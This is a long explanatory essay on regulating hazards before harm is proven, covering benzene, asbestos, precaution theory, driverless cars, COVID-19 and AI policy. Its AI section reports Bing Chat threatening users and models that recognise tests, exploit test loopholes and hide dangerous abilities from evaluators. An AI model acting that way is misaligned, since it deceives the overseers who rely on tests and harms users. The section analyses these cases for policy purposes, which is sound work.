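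OSHA did not try to estimate the risk at 10 ppm. It assumed by default that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. When it proposed a limit of 1 ppm, it asked for comments on whether companies could comply, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. It adopted the new limit in February 1978. OSHA estimated that the change would require $266 million in equipment, about $200 million in other first-year costs and $34 million a year after that, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

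The Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens's plurality opinion became the working rule. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people accept some risk when they drive or breathe city air. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

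The test left OSHA considerable freedom. OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. Stevens also suggested that if the evidence justified only a limit of 5 ppm, OSHA could set that limit and require medical tests for workers exposed to less, to find out whether the limit needed to be stricter.

OSHA might have met this test with evidence it already had. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or one for every 2,000 workers. Most of those workers breathed much less than 10 ppm, so the risk to someone who breathed 10 ppm every day would have been higher, perhaps well above one in a thousand. But OSHA had rejected the witness's calculation because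 it considered the data too poor for any such estimate.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said OSHA had weighed more than 50 volumes of evidence and that the plurality had invented a test Congress never wrote. He argued that when nobody could measure a risk, the ruling placed "the burden of medical uncertainty squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

The case also included an example of research worth waiting for. OSHA had banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although experts did not know whether skin absorbed enough of it to matter. A witness testified that a simple test could settle this. The lower court ruled that OSHA should have had the test done before making an industry change its working methods. The Supreme Court rejected the ban on other grounds.

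### What the benzene delay cost

OSHA restored the 1 ppm limit in 1987, after estimating that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, combined exposure figures for 238,000 workers with risk estimates from three studies. They calculated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths and some deaths from other blood diseases. They concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of a health risk even when it is incomplete.

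OSHA's estimates vary too widely to show that the limit was worth its cost. They imply a total cost of about $770 million over ten years, or between $1.6 million and $26 million for each leukaemia death prevented (roughly $8 million to $126 million in today's money). US agencies now commonly value preventing a death at a little over $10 million, so the limit was worth its cost at $8 million per death but not at $126 million. Counting the other diseases would improve the result.

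The court was also not responsible for the whole delay. Seven of the nine years came after its decision, which explained what OSHA needed to show and suggested a way to act in the meantime.

The 1987 limit may be too lenient. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, OSHA's research arm had recommended 0.1 ppm. The *NCI Cancer Bulletin* describes a 2004 study that found damage to blood cells in workers exposed to less than 1 ppm.

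In 1981, in a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA did not have to show that a standard's benefits exceeded its costs. OSHA later followed Stevens's suggestion about medical tests when it regulated mills that process cottonseed. According to a Justice Department brief, the agency did not find enough evidence of significant risk to justify lower dust levels, but medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to collect the missing evidence. OSHA required the monitoring without setting an exposure limit.

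### The asbestos ban in court

EPA faced an even higher standard when it tried to ban asbestos. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed it to restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but only with the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had rejected the benzene limit before the Supreme Court did.

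In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but ruled that EPA should have started with the mildest measure and worked upwards, showing at each step why it was not enough. EPA had considered only a few alternatives to a ban. It had also not properly examined whether the substitutes were safe, including whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would stop as well with substitute brakes.

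Some parts of EPA's asbestos ban would have cost far more per life saved than the ban as a whole. Banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200–300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years, and the judges pointed out that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people. EPA expected the whole ban to save between 148 and 202 lives for $450–800 million, or about $2–5 million per life. The court could have overturned only the weakest parts, but it struck down nearly the whole ban, leaving mainly the prohibitions on new uses and on products that companies no longer made.

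EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the act for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. It also told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, though the agency could still consider cost when choosing restrictions. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type companies still imported, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to comply. Opponents challenged this ban in the Fifth Circuit too. In June 2025 EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan the following month.

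### Does court review slow regulators down?

Many legal scholars believe cases like these have made US agencies slow and timid, a problem they call *ossification*. On this view, officials who expect a lawsuit spend years answering every possible objection or avoid making rules at all. The law professor Thomas McGarity set out the argument in an influential 1992 article.

The US Government Accountability Office found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to complete a significant standard between 1981 and 2010, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. In 1989 OSHA tried to work faster by setting exposure limits for 428 substances at once. An appeals court overturned them all in 1992 because OSHA had not shown separately that each substance posed a significant risk. Most US workplace exposure limits still date from about 1971.

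Studies of other agencies have found much less delay. William Jordan tracked rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies eventually achieved what they had wanted in about four out of five cases. In 2012, Jason and Susan Yackee examined four decades of Interior Department rules and found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. Richard Pierce replied that the Interior Department was a poor test because few of its rules are as costly and controversial as those of EPA or OSHA.

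Pierce's objection is persuasive. Counts of completed rules also leave out rules officials abandoned or never began, such as the chemical bans EPA did not attempt after 1991. The evidence suggests that court review does little to slow routine rules but can severely delay expensive health rules, especially when the law requires separate proof for each chemical.

Courts can also make regulators act sooner. EPA issued its lead rule in November 1973 because a court had given it 30 days to decide. OSHA tightened its limit for hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that causes lung cancer, only after the campaign group Public Citizen and a trade union won a lawsuit they had filed in 2002. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reports that up to one worker in three would probably have developed cancer after a career of exposure at the old limit. Companies had argued for years that there was no significant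 risk.

### The case for demanding proof

The strongest argument for making regulators prove their case is that they would otherwise have enormous power. The benzene plurality pointed out that thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. If suspicion alone were enough, OSHA could force companies to cut their use of any of these substances as far as they could afford, even if nobody benefited. Justice William Rehnquist went further and argued that Congress had unconstitutionally left officials a choice it should have made itself.

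Needless rules also use money and attention that could protect people from something else. The judges in the asbestos case had good reason to ask whether $30–40 million for each life saved was too much, although their remedy was too broad.

Outside scrutiny can also reveal mistakes. At the benzene hearings, industry representatives challenged the exposure figures in the Ohio study, and OSHA stopped relying on them.

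The same demands sometimes help people who want more protection. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags, saying it was unsure that people would use the belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency cannot justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty", and that the road safety agency had given no good reason for rejecting airbags. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reported that in June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld tighter limits on soot and refused the Trump administration's request to strike them down.

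These arguments support requiring regulators to give reasons and evidence, but they do not show that the evidence must make harm more likely than not. A regulator held to that standard for every hazard could not act on a 40 per cent chance of a disaster, even if it was cheap to prevent. The benzene test avoids this problem only if officials can count the probability itself as the significant risk, as Stevens did in the one-in-a-thousand example.

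### Europe and world trade

The European Union's courts have set a minimum level of evidence for precautionary action. In 1998 EU governments banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because they feared it would breed bacteria resistant to a related human medicine. The EU's own scientific committee had not found enough evidence to justify a ban. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

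In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban. It ruled that governments did not have to wait for full proof of the danger, but could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data had to support their suspicion. Governments could also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality, and the court found that the Council had done so.

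EU courts enforce this standard. In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled against Denmark for banning foods with added vitamins without assessing the danger of each product. In 2018 a lower EU court upheld restrictions on three insecticides that may harm bees but annulled those on a fourth, fipronil, because the European Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. So EU regulators need less proof of danger than OSHA does, but they may still have to show that they considered the consequences of acting.

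World Trade Organization rules are stricter about restrictions on food, animals and plants, since governments can use health as an excuse to protect their own farmers. A restriction must normally be based on a risk assessment. If there is too little evidence for one, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". Japan required exporters to prove separately for each variety of fruit that their treatment killed a pest, the codling moth. It lost a case over this requirement in 1999, partly because it had neither looked for better evidence nor reviewed the measure within a reasonable time.

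The duty to keep looking for evidence is a good way to stop "temporary" rules from becoming permanent, but it is hard to enforce. In 1998, the EU lost a WTO case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 2003, it reclassified the ban on five of the six hormones as provisional. The ban remained in place, and in 2009 the EU and the United States settled the dispute by agreeing on a quota for hormone-free beef.

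### "Gold standard science"

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, changed how US agencies should handle uncertainty. It requires them to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent and open about error. Agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are otherwise relevant to the decision.

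One of the order's examples is a dispute over Maine's lobster fishery, whose ropes can entangle endangered right whales. The US fisheries agency had used pessimistic assumptions to give the whales the benefit of the doubt. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the law required the agency to judge what was likely rather than assume the worst. The ruling is consistent with the action threshold, which already allows for the severity of the harm.

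The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order for confronting science's "reproducibility crisis", in which many published findings fail to hold up when researchers repeat the work. FABBS's *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from a federation of behavioural science societies, objects that the order lets a political appointee decide which findings need correcting and discipline the people responsible.

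Another risk is that officials will discard evidence that fails the criteria and then treat the hazard as zero. Nobody can repeat the bombing of Hiroshima or the exposures in an old benzene factory, although other scientists can reanalyse the data. The order cannot change the level of proof that an act of Congress requires, and like other executive orders it gives nobody a right to sue. Courts will therefore mostly consider it when someone challenges a particular regulation.

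### The greenhouse-gas endangerment finding

The largest current dispute about proof goes back to the wording in the Ethyl case. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act's section on vehicle emissions to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, which confirmed that EPA did not need to prove actual harm. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the act, and that EPA could cite uncertainty as a reason not to decide whether they were dangerous only if the uncertainty was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgement.

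EPA concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public and that vehicle emissions contributed to the danger. The D.C. Circuit upheld this *endangerment finding* in 2012, and it became the legal basis for most federal climate rules.

On 12 February 2026, EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Its draft had disputed the scientific evidence, citing a report by five researchers the Energy Department had chosen for their contrarian views. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*, reports that EPA removed this material from the final version and relied on legal arguments.

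EPA's main argument is that the section covers only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure". The law firm Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards* notes that EPA also wants more than an "attenuated chain of causation" between emissions and harm. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit described the same section as allowing "a somewhat attenuated chain of causation". But the court was referring to the link between exhaust and polluted air, not the link between polluted air and harm, and the lead case did not depend on that remark.

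EPA also argues that the standards are futile. According to the American Public Power Association, EPA found that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material effect on climate change. By EPA's 2009 figures, those vehicles produced about 4 per cent of the world's emissions. Wright's sleeping-pill comparison applies here, since almost any single source of a global pollutant looks unimportant by itself. The comparison is a weaker answer here than it was for lead, because most of the lead in the air came from petrol. Still, preventing a small share of a very large harm can be worth the cost, so EPA would need to compare the benefit with the cost before dismissing the standards as pointless.

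More climate research would do little to settle what the section covers. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger". But in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so judges will have to interpret the section themselves.

Opponents filed the first challenge on 18 February 2026, and a coalition including Massachusetts and California followed in March. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the finding, reports that the D.C. Circuit's April schedule set no dates for the main arguments. In July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause because EPA had replaced its futility analysis after public comment closed. Menton accuses them of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones,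 2026) reported that the case was still pending on 19 November.

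## Can precaution itself block good decisions?

In the fipronil case, the EU court faulted the European Commission for looking at only one side of the decision. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls a strong precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" and argues that it gives no guidance to anyone who looks at both sides.

### Sunstein's objection

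Strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Wingspread statement, require officials to regulate an activity that might do harm, even if nobody can show that harm is likely. But regulation might do harm too. It can take away something useful, push people towards a more dangerous substitute, or use up money that would have protected them from something else. Officials usually can't prove these harms in advance either, but the strong principle applies without proof. It therefore forbids the regulation it requires. It also forbids doing nothing, and a compromise carries some of both risks, so the principle rules out every option.

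Sunstein's examples include new medicines and nuclear power. Approving a drug quickly may expose patients to unknown side effects, but demanding more trials leaves other patients untreated. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and replaced most of the lost electricity with coal power and imports. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that this cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution.

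If the precautionary principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it helpful. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein argues that it works only for people who "wear blinders" and see some of the risks but not others. Psychology helps explain which risks they see. People overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, such as a famous accident, and may ignore how improbable a frightening outcome is. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so a drug's side effects trouble them more than the cures they would miss without it. Many also assume that nature is benign unless humans interfere.

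The logical part of this objection applies only to wordings that treat every possible harm alike. It doesn't apply to the Rio wording, which only stops officials from using uncertainty as an excuse. Sunstein also accepts, in *Paralyzing Principle*, that paying to avoid a small chance of disaster can be sensible, like buying insurance. The psychological part applies more widely, because an official with a reasonable rule can still count the deaths from a reactor accident and forget those from coal smoke.

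### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by taking risks, noticing what goes wrong and recovering from it, an ability he called *resilience*. The alternative is *anticipation*, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers. He objected that when an authority allows no trial until someone has shown that it will cause no errors, this precaution also prevents people from learning what would have made them safer.

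According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, he argued that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. For example, many manufacturers that removed bisphenol A from plastics because of its hormonal effects switched to a close relative, bisphenol S, which laboratory studies later found had similar effects.

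However, trial and error works only when people notice their errors soon and can survive them. With asbestos, each generation of managers learned only about the errors of the one before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error is no use against a disaster that would end humanity, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

Wildavsky knew about this limit. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1988 book, Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. But it is hard to tell when prevention is needed. Wildavsky preferred resilience when people cannot predict what will go wrong, but then they may also be unable to predict whether they could recover from it.

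### When should the worst case decide?

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, tried to rescue precaution by limiting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended the *maximin* rule, which tells people to compare the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule would be absurd, because crossing the road could always kill you. Gardiner borrowed conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice to say when it is reasonable:

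- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

He added that they should consider only realistic possibilities. This requirement answers an objection by Neil Manson, who pointed out in 2002 that people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any precaution. For example, cutting greenhouse-gas emissions might cause an economic depression, which might lead to a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, the principle forbids cutting emissions as well as continuing them. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that the threat must be realistic.

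Gardiner's conditions for using maximin exclude many of Sunstein's dilemmas. Delaying a medicine for a fatal disease does not meet them, because patients will die while they wait and so delay does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. The conditions fit better when a product is impossible to recall, might do enormous harm and would bring only modest benefits.

But the conditions don't specify how realistic a possibility has to be, which is often what people are arguing about. Nobody would have called the danger to the ozone layer realistic before 1974. *There is no core to precaution* makes a different criticism. It uses examples from navigation to argue that people take precautions through many different practices, which no single rule can capture.

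### Steel's consistency test

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. People can fill in the blanks differently for different problems, but the result has to be *proportional*, which means passing tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that if a version of the principle recommends a precaution, it must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency favours the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

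Suppose German officials decided to close nuclear reactors because the reactors could plausibly kill thousands of people. By the same standard, they could not replace the reactors with coal plants, whose smoke certainly kills people. They could consistently replace them with wind turbines, or keep the reactors running until the country had built enough turbines. The precautionary principle therefore gives guidance once officials apply it to the substitute as well as to the original hazard.

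The 1976 swine flu decision is a harder case. If the precautionary principle applied only to harms as large as an epidemic with many thousands of deaths, vaccination was consistent with it, because nobody expected the vaccine to kill on that scale. Efficiency would then have favoured storing the vaccine, if officials could have distributed it in time. But if a few deaths were enough for the principle to apply, it would have counted against vaccination too. Steel's tests remove contradictions after someone has chosen how much harm matters, and that choice depends on values.

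A workable precautionary principle also has to allow some trade-offs between avoiding catastrophe and gaining other benefits. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that a rule which always prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe conflicts with other reasonable requirements, including that a large enough benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in the risk. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends the argument to cases where nobody can give precise probabilities.

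### Choosing an option that works in many futures

*Robust decision-making* is a more practical method for the same kind of problem. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, set it out in 2003. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than trying to agree on the most likely one. They then look for what a plan's failures have in common and try to change the plan so that it copes better. They can also choose warning signs for when to switch plans later.

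Analysts often judge a plan by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. A robust plan has low regret in most or all futures. The table shows the losses from three ways of handling a new product. Nobody knows how likely the product is to be harmless, moderately harmful or severely harmful.

| Option | Loss if harmless | Loss if moderately harmful | Loss if severely harmful | Worst loss | Largest regret |
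|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Limited use with monitoring | 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Unrestricted use | 0 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 150 |

Under maximin, the ban is the best choice because its worst loss, 50 units, is the smallest. Compared with limited use, the ban loses 10 units less if the product is severely harmful, but 30 or 40 units more if it isn't. Someone who wants to keep regret low will choose limited use, which is never more than 10 units worse than the best option. The ban has a lower expected loss than limited use only if the chance of severe harm is above 75 per cent, or above 80 per cent if the product is otherwise sure to be harmless. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is below that threshold.

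If even limited use could lead to an irreversible disaster with a loss of 1,000 units, the largest regret for limited use becomes 950, and both rules lead to the ban. Gardiner's worst-case reasoning and robust decision-making therefore tend to lead to the same choice when an error would be irreversible, and to different choices when the worst case is only slightly worse than the alternative.

The method can't make up for a poor list of futures. If the analysts leave out the disaster, limited use will look robust when it isn't. Regret also depends on which options are compared, so adding one that nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first.

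### Driverless cars

About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024. Driverless cars could prevent many of these deaths, so keeping them off the road is not necessarily the safe choice, but releasing them too early could kill people who would otherwise have lived. Researchers at RAND tried to estimate how much testing would settle whether to release them, and how much harm waiting would do.

#### How many miles would prove them safe?

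Road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used that rate to calculate that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, which is an application of the 3/*n* rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

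That is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were really 20 per cent safer than people, an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it would require about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet. For a 5 per cent improvement, the figure is 215 billion miles. These numbers are optimistic, since the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known and unchanging. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the report omits similar calculations that others made for aircraft software more than twenty years earlier.

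Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving before the public started using them. They recommended other tests, such as simulations, as well as pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate would take far fewer miles, about 160 million.

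#### What would waiting cost?

The following year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a form of robust decision-making to estimate the cost of delay. They simulated 500 futures, with different assumptions about how fast the cars improved, how quickly people adopted them and how safe ordinary cars became. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures:

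| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term in every modelled future, and over the short term in most of them. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early-release future, they become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the cautious regulator would have allowed any to go on sale.

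The first assumption is hard to satisfy. By the formula in Kalra's earlier *Driving to Safety*, showing that cars cause 10 per cent fewer deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator who wanted to release the cars once they were 10 per cent safer could not tell when they had reached that point. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that even releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall, if they then improved quickly. But pedestrians would bear some of the extra risk without having agreed to it.

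Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.)

#### What happened

In 2020, nobody could buy the car described in RAND's early-release scenario. Instead, Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and then expanded one city at a time. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58). The difference in serious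 crashes is much too large to be due to chance.

These figures come from the company itself and cover city streets, not freeways, in places with little snow. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar result. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The difference was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, and there was no sign of a difference in Austin, where data were limited.

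Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show from deaths alone whether they are safer than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely have shown that the cars were no worse. The record isn't perfect, either, because in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco killed someone by hitting a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. If California and Arizona had waited for proof based on deaths, they would still be waiting, and by Waymo's estimate people would have suffered several hundred more injury crashes.

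This evidence supports releasing cars gradually and monitoring the results. It does not support RAND's rule of releasing them once they are 10 per cent better than human drivers, because nobody has tried that. It also does not show that other companies' cars are safe. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those cars because companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and regulators could make this a condition of using the roads.

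A good average can also hide particular dangers. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car should not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human driver, even if it prevents crashes overall. Waymo's figures show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but in December 2025 the company had to recall its software because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses.

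One of Waymo's competitors faced the backlash that Kalra feared. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had withheld video of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Regulators had acted against the company whose conduct worried them and let Waymo keep operating.

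### The COVID-19 dispute of March 2020

A new epidemic allows much less time for a gradual approach. On 17 March 2020 John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his work on unreliable research, warned on the medical news site *STAT* of "a fiasco in the making". Governments were closing schools and confining people to their homes without knowing how many people had the coronavirus, how deadly it was or whether the measures worked. Above all, Ioannidis wanted them to test random samples of the population. He feared that long lockdowns would do more harm than the disease.

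His best evidence was the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where about 700 people had caught the virus and seven had died. Cruise passengers are mostly old, so he adjusted for age, and he also allowed for the small numbers. He concluded that the virus might kill from 0.05 to 1 per cent of the people it infected. If it infected 1 per cent of Americans and killed 0.3 per cent of those infected, about 10,000 would die.

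Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied in *STAT* the next day that people knew enough to act. He agreed that they needed better data, but the virus had already overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy, and without control measures there was no reason to expect it to stop spreading before much of the population had caught it. Social distancing would also give researchers time to learn more.

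Lipsitch was right about the immediate decision, as Ioannidis's own range of fatality rates shows. If an uncontrolled epidemic infected 60 per cent of Americans, the lowest rate in the range implied about 100,000 deaths, and the highest about 2 million. A survey might have shown where in the range the true rate lay, but either death toll would have justified early measures such as cancelling large events. Waiting was also unusually dangerous because recorded deaths in the United States were doubling about every three days in late March, a rate at which an epidemic grows 25-fold in two weeks.

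The United States passed 10,000 deaths in early April 2020 and a million in 2022. The range for the fatality rate was fairly accurate, since most later estimates for the first months put it between about 0.5 and 1 per cent in wealthy countries. The assumption that only 1 per cent of people would catch the virus was much less accurate. By February 2022, blood tests indicated that more than half of Americans had been infected.

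In November 2025, Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The inquiry also thought that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the government had introduced milder restrictions while they could still work.

Ioannidis has a better case about what governments did next. Many kept schools closed for months, and a 2023 review of 42 studies in 15 countries found that children had lost about a third of a school year's learning. Sweden kept its schools open for younger children, and a study there found no loss in their reading. Governments also did little to find out which of their measures worked. Norwegian researchers showed that such testing was possible in the spring of 2020, when they randomly chose which members of Oslo gyms could go back.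 Among 3,764 people, they found one infection, which the person had probably caught at work.

In late April 2020, a month into lockdown, Britain began the kind of random survey that Ioannidis had asked for. The survey still produced some of the most useful data of the pandemic.

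## Should governments regulate AI before its dangers are demonstrated?

Many of the dangers people argue about in AI would come from systems that developers haven't built yet, so governments can't measure them with a survey, as Britain did with the coronavirus. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

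The report does not recommend a policy. The dilemma is harder for some policies than for others. Banning a kind of AI model could cost a great deal if the danger turned out not to be real. Making developers report accidents would cost much less, so it needs less evidence to justify it. Much of the dispute since 2024 has been about which measures cost little enough to adopt now.

### Why the evidence lags

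In the year before Bengio and colleagues published their report, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. At that pace, developers will have replaced the systems in a year-long study by the time it is finished. Asbestos manufacturers could also call the evidence against them outdated, because their factories had become less dusty since it was collected. With AI, old evidence may instead understate the danger, because the systems are becoming more capable, unless safeguards have improved just as fast.

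Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the decisions that had led to them. Other developers could have learned from one.

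Tests are a weak substitute for this knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly measured its general ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests.

Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and hide the ability, that chance rises to 13 per cent. The test result looks the same either way, so officials may not know which chance applies.

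### The veto of SB 1047

The dispute reached California's governor in 2024, after the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

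Lofgren was right about the evidence, but nobody would have expected mass casualties yet, even if later models were going to be dangerous. The lack of evidence was a better argument against the details of the bill, because legislators had to guess which models would need controlling. Newsom objected that the bill might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) shows how quickly that guess would have failed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. The bill's $100 million threshold would have been largely obsolete within months, and changing it would have required new legislation.

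### Strong evidence before strong measures

Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal" policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Their best argument is that a costly, hard-to-reverse measure may protect nobody if it is aimed at the wrong risk. They therefore wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Restricting a chatbot prevents little harm if an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine.

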